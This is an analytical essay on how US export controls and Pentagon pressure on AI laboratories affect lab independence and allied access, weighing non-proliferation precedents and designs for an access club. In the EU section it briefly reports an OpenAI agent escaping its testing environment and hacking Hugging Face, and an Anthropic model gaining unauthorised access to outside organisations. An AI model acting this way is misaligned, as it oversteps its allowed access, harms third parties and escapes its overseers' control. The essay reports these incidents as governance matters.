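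## Does using access as diplomacy threaten the independence of AI laboratories?

An ally that keeps buying American models depends on companies as well as on Washington. A laboratory has a commercial reason to keep foreign customers connected, and it can argue with officials or sue them. But it can protect its customers this way only if it still makes its own decisions, above all about which uses of its models to refuse, whom to serve, when to release a model, what to publish and whom to employ. Laws and contracts limit these choices, and hardly anyone thinks a laboratory should be free to sell to anyone. The worry is that officials who control its foreign sales could use that control to change decisions that the law leaves to the company.

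### Refusing military uses

The best test of a laboratory's freedom to refuse government demands began before the government had restricted any ally's access to a model. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By early 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet do either safely.

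On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

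Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

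Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but later dropped this argument. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote the memo behind the designation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

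The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law, which dates from 2018, and upheld the Pentagon's decision on September 25 by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority cited occasions when Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI.

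Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is fair, but it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Its case against Anthropic therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

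On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

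Anthropic kept both restrictions and survived, so a laboratory can still refuse the government. But Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, valued at $965 billion in May. A smaller laboratory that relied on federal contracts would probably have given in. The government also had a ready substitute, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

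### Choosing customers and release dates

Officials have had more influence over whom laboratories serve. Anthropic dropped SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked, and CNBC's sources say the government now approves the lists of organisations that may use the strongest cyber models.

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 without any published order. It had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the government's order took Anthropic's models offline. Its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said that OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities and, at their request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

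OpenAI made the formal decision, and telling the government who its partners are is a weaker commitment than asking permission to serve them. But it is hard to regard the request as ordinary advice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused one. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published by Axios in May, reported that laboratories were already cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

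Anthropic made four commitments when the government lifted its export controls on June 30:

1. **Early access.** Designated agencies can test certain new models and their safeguards before general release.
2. **Information sharing.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and provide its threat intelligence reports before it publishes them.
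3. **Joint research.** Dedicated teams will work on "shared government priorities", with a significant allocation of computing power.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will help the government and other companies develop a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of its commitments only expand existing work. None of the published commitments lets officials veto a release or a publication, and none concerns foreign customers or military uses. But the exact terms are secret, and breaking them could bring the controls back. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean only a repaired safeguard or almost anything else.

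### Publishing and hiring

Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to treat the company as a risk. If officials can treat public criticism as a security problem, laboratories have a reason to keep quiet about their disagreements with the government, including those over which foreigners should have access to their models. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

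Anthropic has so far continued to criticise the government publicly. In the June 30 announcement, it again disputed the evidence behind the government's order, adding that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It's harder to know whether other laboratories have held back, because a company that decides not to criticise the government leaves no public record. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what models say as a condition of release. It gives no example, although Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI".

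The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A laboratory that expected another such order might assign Americans to its most advanced projects or hire fewer foreigners. No laboratory has publicly said it is doing so. Allies might benefit if some of their researchers returned home, as the planners of a joint allied programme hope, but the researchers would lose opportunities because of disputes they had no part in.

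### How a control on foreigners disciplines an American company

No general law requires a company to ask permission before it releases a model to Americans, but an export control can have much the same effect. The June order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from its American customers too, while its rivals' models stayed on sale. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown could hinder it.

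According to Stan, Emil Michael agreed in an interview published on October 19 that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said the Justice Department could also act against the companies. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, and was responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories. He recalled that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw Fable. The original report is The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

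This goes further than the government's justification in June, when Sacks said officials had acted reluctantly over one faulty safeguard. Failing to "cooperate" could also mean declining an early test, keeping an unapproved foreign customer or refusing a military use. Michael cannot impose export controls himself, because the Commerce Department issues the letters and the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. But a laboratory has to take him seriously because the department has already done what he described.

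Michael cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent. He had a point, since the Clinton administration's key recovery policy also used foreign sales to influence what American firms designed. But those rules were public and applied to every seller, whereas the June order was sent to one company in a private letter.

Foreign customers have the most to lose from this method. A bank in Frankfurt can do everything Anthropic asks and still lose its service because of an unrelated dispute between Anthropic and the White House. A laboratory under pressure also has a reason to give up a foreign customer before anything more valuable, and SK Telecom may have been an early example. Customers may also doubt the product. After Lotus Notes and Crypto AG, a foreign ministry might reasonably ask what a supplier's teams are doing for its home government, and Anthropic's promise to work on government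 priorities makes that question harder to answer.

### Why laboratories should not decide alone

An independent laboratory can be as much of an obstacle to an ally as Washington. In April, Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners by its own criteria, and an excluded government could only ask the company to reconsider. ENISA spent most of its hundred-day wait negotiating while no export control was in force. Many people would think it strange for a private company to decide which countries get a powerful tool for breaking into computers, when makers of fighter aircraft cannot decide which countries get their planes.

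Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same argument about military uses for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces have come to rely on. The appeals court's majority similarly thought the president and the defence secretary should weigh such risks. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, thinks a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

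Laboratories also conduct their own diplomacy. They negotiate with heads of government about national security, although voters cannot remove their executives. At Evian, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, attended a meeting with Trump and the other G7 leaders. Macron discussed ways around the American ban with Amodei while the ban was still in force. Anthropic has since said that its commitments to the US government could be the beginnings of a template for global coordination, and has announced its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

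This is a strong case for public control over foreign access to the most dangerous capabilities. It doesn't justify punishing a company for public criticism or using its foreign sales to settle an unrelated dispute. The Pentagon could also more simply have responded to Anthropic's refusal by buying from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers.

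### When laboratories gain from government control

Close ties with the government could also make the largest laboratories too powerful. In May, two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models, including Mythos. A laboratory whose models officials want that badly can bargain for favourable rules, and perhaps for help keeping its foreign customers.

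The leading companies are also writing some of the standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and a shared scale might have prevented some of the confusion in June. But if the government adopted the scale, smaller laboratories would have to meet a standard that their largest competitors wrote.

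In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The companies also wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already argued against slowing down, and Parekh agreed with him.

Michael is also suspicious of such requests. He described companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous because they want to keep their rivals from doing it first. That motive is plausible, but a company worried about safety would make the same request, because a slowdown that bound only one laboratory would achieve little. A proposal's exemptions and thresholds are better evidence of its purpose than whether it covers competitors.

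Rivals can also benefit when the government punishes one company. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. There is no evidence that it acted in bad faith. However, when officials make decisions by phone and do not publish their reasons, a competitor can influence them more easily than in a formal process.

This protection is limited because the government cannot make foreign laboratories follow its rules. The Next Web points out that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported the new approval of partner lists. Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the launch "concerning" and warned, in effect, that the US would lose the race if it "bogged itself down" while others ignored its rules.

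### Which safeguards would help?

In *Fable and Mythos are back*, Kahn (2026) criticises the government for lifting the June controls without creating transparent rules for future releases. Anthropic wants Congress to put such rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal.

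| Safeguard | Risk it would reduce | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statute defining the power | Officials stretching export law to control domestic releases | Broad wording could make almost any order lawful |
| Published criteria | Laboratories guessing what officials want; foreign customers unable to plan | Some tests would stay classified, and large companies might shape the rest |
| Written reasons | Retaliation or favouritism under a security pretext | Officials could still withhold sensitive evidence |
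| A fast appeal | An unlawful order outlasting the useful life of a model | Judges tend to defer on national security |
| Equal treatment | Punishing one laboratory or protecting its rivals | Small laboratories would find the same duties harder to meet |

The Pentagon dispute gives some evidence about how these safeguards work. Congress had required the defence secretary to consider less intrusive measures before making a designation under the older procurement law, and to explain the decision to its committees. The government admitted making procedural errors. Those duties mattered because Anthropic could enforce them in court. Written reasons also helped, because Lin could see that the government's explanations had changed.

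A laboratory fighting an export order would have a weaker case than Anthropic had against its designation. Lin ruled that the designation was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of review. The laboratory could still argue that officials had violated its right to free speech, though the appeals court rejected that argument in Anthropic's other case. A law letting courts review controls on AI models would therefore protect laboratories more than one that only listed officials' duties.

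The speed of the courts matters as much as the right to appeal. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the appeals court took 200 days on an expedited schedule. The export order lasted 18 days. The appeals court had refused to suspend the designation in April because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it thought the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" compared with the danger of interfering during a military conflict. A laboratory that loses a model for months might not win its case until after it had released a successor.

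Equal treatment would help only if the government defined which models were covered. In June officials said no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos, but Axios had reported in May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. Without a published threshold, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could tell whether the government was applying the same rule to both.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for measures between inaction and a shutdown. For example, an order could require a laboratory to block one type of request until it had repaired a safeguard. Such an order would do less harm to foreign customers than a shutdown and give officials a weaker threat to use in other disputes. But it might make officials more willing to intervene, so they would still need to give reasons.

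Published criteria would probably help allies most, because a foreign ministry could check in advance whether it qualified for a model and what might cause it to lose access. A right of appeal would help them less if only the laboratory could use it. In June, Anthropic had plausible grounds to challenge the export order but chose to negotiate, and its foreign customers had no say in that decision.

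## What does this mean for international AI governance?

Washington could set published criteria for access to restricted models alone, or several countries could agree on them. An agreement might also strengthen AI governance more widely, because most international commitments on AI are voluntary and governments get little for signing them. Governments want access, so suppliers could offer it to countries that follow shared rules. The United States could also use access to pursue its own aims. The best-known attempt to trade access to a dangerous technology for compliance with common rules is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

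### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to spread civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to help exchange equipment and knowledge for it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

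These checks are possible because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to detect the loss of a "significant quantity". The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. If a state cannot explain a gap, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

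In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American pressure and protection also restrained allies such as South Korea. The treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India never joined, and made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

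Researchers disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology helps nuclear weapons spread. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argues that a power programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. If he is right, civilian assistance gives suppliers leverage, but they use it mainly to enforce a published rule.

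Suppliers have also made an exception to that rule for strategic reasons. After India's test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later required importers to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the US, which wanted India as a partner. The exemption gave India access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty, and Pakistan did not get one.

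### Carrying the bargain over to AI

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. It proposes that the US and its allies regulate their own frontier AI to reduce risks to the public and to global security, and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

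*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things countries could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and the money AI earns. The choice affects how much influence the giver keeps. If the recipient later breaks the rules, a supplier can end hosted access the same day, but the recipient would keep any chips or money it had already received. However, hosted access does the least to make the recipient self-reliant, which the paper discusses as one reason for sharing.

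The nuclear comparison has other limits. The treaty could allow countries to share reactors while banning bombs, but a model that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker too. Anthropic tried to separate the two uses by releasing the same model as Fable and Mythos, and the June dispute was about whether that separation held. Allies would also be reluctant to promise not to build frontier models, which would be the closest equivalent to giving up the bomb. Under a realistic AI bargain, they would promise only to handle shared models responsibly.

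### What an ally would promise

An ally could reasonably make four promises in return for access to a restricted model. How easily anyone could verify them depends on whether the ally uses the model on the supplier's servers or holds the weights itself.

| The ally's promise | Checks with hosted access | Checks if the ally holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model secure | The supplier requires physical login keys, and outside auditors test the ally's systems | Inspectors visit the data centre and try to break in |
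| Use it only for agreed purposes | The supplier reviews its logs | Inspectors rely on the ally's own records, or on tamper-resistant monitoring built into the machines |
| Pass it to nobody else | The supplier looks for logins from unexpected places and unusual volumes of use | Very hard; a hidden fingerprint might trace a leaked copy afterwards |
| Report incidents | The supplier compares reports with its logs | Other countries compare reports with what victims say |

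Hosted access makes verification much easier, but it exposes the ally's work to the host, including any flaws its agencies find in government software. IAEA inspections of sensitive sites raise a similar problem, and the 1997 Model Additional Protocol lets a state cover secret equipment as long as inspectors can still make their checks. An AI agreement could keep the logs in the ally's country, filter them automatically, and send only suspicious requests to a joint team.

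The no-transfer promise is weak even for a hosted model, because the ally can pass on what the model finds. An agency that used Mythos to discover a flaw in a common browser could give it to its own spies instead of telling the maker. Suppliers could require the agency to report each flaw to the software's maker within a set time, and the maker could confirm receipt, but neither side could prove that the agency had reported everything.

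Incident reporting has to bind suppliers as well, because some of the best-known incidents began in American laboratories. In return, allies would also want suppliers to promise notice before a cut-off, written reasons for it, and no unrelated demands while the allies kept the rules. An ally would know if a supplier cut off access without notice, but it could not easily tell whether the stated reasons were true.

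### How can Europe enforce its rules on a model it cannot examine?

EU law already requires suppliers to open their models to a foreign regulator. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the American executive order of June 2, which also gives a government access to models. The Commission's AI Office acts under a published law, whereas American officials decide which models to see using a threshold that may be classified.

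The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it is weakest for models that Europeans cannot use. Under an order like the one in June, Anthropic would need an American licence to let the AI Office run Fable 5, and the Office could fine it for refusing access. That conflict has not arisen, because the US government lifted the order a month before the EU's powers began.

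The EU AI Office began its first enforcement case by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these cases, perhaps because at least one of the agents was still in testing.

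The Office can learn a lot without running a restricted model. It can demand test results and safety plans, hire independent experts, and test Fable, the public version, itself. But testing Fable would not show how the same model behaves without its safeguards. The Office needs the laboratory's cooperation to find that out, and RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

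ENISA's access to Mythos 5 does not fill this gap, because ENISA uses the model for defence and does not enforce the AI Act. The Act may even give laboratories a reason to delay access for European organisations, since admitting them to a restricted programme makes it harder to argue that the model is not on the European market. The EU could respond by banning the model, but that would deny its own companies the access they had been asking Washington for.

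### What the security institutes share

AI security institutes have an easier relationship with the laboratories than the AI Office does, because most of the institutes cannot issue fines. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network, which now describes its focus as the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that any member could download.

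Only a few institutes test unreleased models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Officials from other countries in the network, such as Kenya and South Korea, can therefore learn how to test models but may not get access to the newest ones.

Britain's early access probably owed more to its institute than to the alliance. At a summit Britain hosted in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test models before release, five months before the British and American institutes signed their own agreement. Britain then hired enough specialists to find problems the companies wanted to know about. Japan, another close American ally, founded an institute in early 2024 but has not published comparable tests of unreleased American models. The alliance still matters,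 since Washington would hardly have tolerated the same arrangement with a rival, but the June cut-off reportedly still applied to the British institute.

An outside institute can also check whether Washington treats companies alike. On July 10, Fortune reported that a British agency believed OpenAI's latest model probably had cyber vulnerabilities similar to the one that led to the controls on Fable. The US government had not imposed export controls on OpenAI. Allied governments could use findings like this to challenge an American decision if their institutes kept the right to publish.

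The American institute, CAISI, has little say over who gets access. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the June executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency the lead on early access, while CAISI's parent body has only an advisory role. Good relations between two testing institutes may therefore do little to protect an ally's access if another part of the US government decides to cut it off.

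### What did the G7 agree at Evian?

The G7 leaders committed to very little on AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement has no deadline, no testing requirement and nothing on who may use restricted models.

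Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a stronger pledge on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but does not say which of the summit's nine declarations contains it. The pledge is not in the growth statement and may come from the declaration on protecting children online.

In his closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron said a number of democracies had also agreed to build a platform to set common standards and share information on security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. On September 22 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

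The G7's digital ministers met online on October 20 and did not create the board. According to the chair's statement, as described in the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), the ministers wanted a coordinated approach to information about risks and incidents, and favoured using existing bodies and voluntary work with developers. They listed a high-level group to connect the G7's separate digital, cyber, finance and foreign-policy channels as one option. They also pointed to the Japanese-led Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers publish reports on their own safety practices. The number of organisations reporting rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but a company can still decline to report without losing anything.

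This slow progress is partly a result of how France planned the summit. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says the hosts avoided subjects the US would not engage on, including broad digital governance.

### A coalition led by Washington

The heads of the American laboratories were more ambitious than the governments. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that at the summit's closed lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted governments to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on common rules for who may use the strongest models. The proposed coalition would have excluded China. PYMNTS relays reports that Canada's prime minister,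 Mark Carney, agreed that the US could lead on standards.

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Semafor reported that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, hoped the standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Two weeks later in the Financial Times, Altman explicitly tied access to participation, proposing a US-led forum that makes the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

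This is the non-proliferation bargain, with the large difference that the main supplier would also run the forum. Altman cited the IAEA as a model, but that agency answers to a board of many governments, including rivals of the US. Carney pointed to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. It cannot punish members and relies on common standards and peer review. It also includes China, which the coalition would not.

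Any of these plans would benefit the laboratories by giving them one set of rules in place of many and a more secure foreign market. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that they also want to take part in writing the rules. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to give them no vote on who qualifies for access, but it doesn't make common testing standards a bad idea.

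The Trump administration has rejected the idea of global governance. In February Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reports that in September G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina asked countries to avoid regulations that would hinder innovation. Yet four months after Kratsios's speech, the administration imposed the strictest control so far on foreigners' use of AI. These positions are consistent if officials mainly object to other countries having a say. They might then accept an American-led club, but would not accept a body that could overrule Washington.

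### Does tiered access help?

The safety case for restricted access is sound but limited. Holding back the strongest hacking tools gives defenders a head start of several months before similar open-weight models appear. The prospect of access may also encourage better security. Anthropic made the organisations it invited in June meet its security requirements before they could use Mythos, and the Commission is building a secure testing platform partly so that Europeans can work with advanced models. Neither example proves this effect, since the organisations and the Commission might have improved their security anyway.

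A head start helps only the defenders who have the tools, and ENISA missed most of the first head start. Suppliers could reduce this problem without giving allies accounts, by scanning their critical software on request and returning the results.

Tiered access also creates ranks among allies. Al Majalla says the West has become stratified under American technology, with some allies trusted fully and others treated as ordinary customers. The pattern in 2026 was less orderly, because access depended on when an organisation asked, which laboratory it dealt with and what Washington was worried about at the time. This unpredictability may do more damage than an open ranking, which would at least show a government how to move up. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe said many countries in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, were seeking reassurance about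 access to American models.

Restrictions probably also push some users towards Chinese models. The same participants said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Low prices and freely available weights would attract many of these users anyway, so the effect of the June order is hard to isolate.

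Poorer countries have the least to bargain with. A UN scientific panel found that the US holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments' top priority was help with building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Twenty-nine countries have signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing presents as a partner for countries that want their own AI. Participants in the dialogue thought the organization offered few clear commitments, but it would look better to poorer countries if an American club offered them nothing.

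Access seems to work better as a reward for adopting shared rules than as a way for one state to pursue its own aims. Canada and Australia changed their export laws when they knew exactly what they would get in return, and the new laws protected the technology that the US was sharing. A threat can work faster against a country in an emergency, as it did with Ukraine, but it gives that country a reason to find another supplier. A reward also depends on the supplier's power to withhold access, so the two approaches differ mainly in who writes the conditions and whether those conditions can include settling a trade dispute.

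### Three designs

Governments could organise access in three main ways. One government could keep its own list of approved users, as Washington did in June 2026. Several governments could form a club that publishes common criteria and admits any country or organisation that meets them. Or governments could create a treaty body with its own staff, inspectors and governing board, like the IAEA.

| Design | Speed | Fairness | Secrecy | Resistance to political use |
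|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral list | Days | Poor; those left out may never learn why | High, since no other government sees the evidence | Low |
| Club with published criteria | Months to set up, then days or weeks for each applicant | Good for members, weaker for countries that cannot afford the security | Moderate; members share some evidence and keep some tests secret | Moderate; a dominant supplier can ignore the rules or leave |
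| Treaty body | Years | Best on paper, as poorer states would have a vote | Low, because rivals would sit on the board | High against one state, though several powers could block decisions |

The unilateral list is best suited to an emergency, such as a laboratory discovering that a restricted model is leaking, because officials can act without waiting for a committee. It works poorly for routine access because officials can add a condition to the list without telling anyone, and an ally that is refused cannot show that a similar country was accepted.

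A treaty body would give poorer states the strongest position, but it would probably come too late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force, while a restricted model can have a successor within months. If the body included China, sharing evidence would also be difficult, because proving that a model can break into a power grid may mean showing how. Inspectors could check security practices and confirm, without seeing detailed results, that laboratories had run certain tests. They would struggle to find an undeclared training run, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

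A club with published criteria is the most promising design for allies. The US did something similar in 1998, when it relaxed its encryption controls for banks in countries whose money-laundering laws it considered acceptable. An AI club could set security standards for agencies, hospitals and banks, accept audits by any member's institute, and require written reasons for a refusal. As a practical form of benefit sharing, richer members could pay for security improvements in poorer countries that wanted to join.

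The main weakness of such a club is that its members would be unequal. The Missile Technology Control Regime coordinates many exporters, whereas nearly all the strongest closed models come from companies under American law. Other members could offer customers, testing skills and parts of the chip supply chain, but they could not outvote the US on an American export control. A workable compromise would let the US suspend a member immediately in an emergency, then require it to explain why to the others within a few weeks and restore access unless the risk continued. The US could still break this commitment, but the other members would be able to tell that it had.

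The US would also have to want the access club. Officials might value it because allies that trust American supply have less reason to build their own systems or buy Chinese ones, but an administration that prefers to negotiate case by case would lose some freedom to do so. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, if it can bring in both the US and China. The access club could begin without China, and perhaps with only the few allies whose institutes already test American models.
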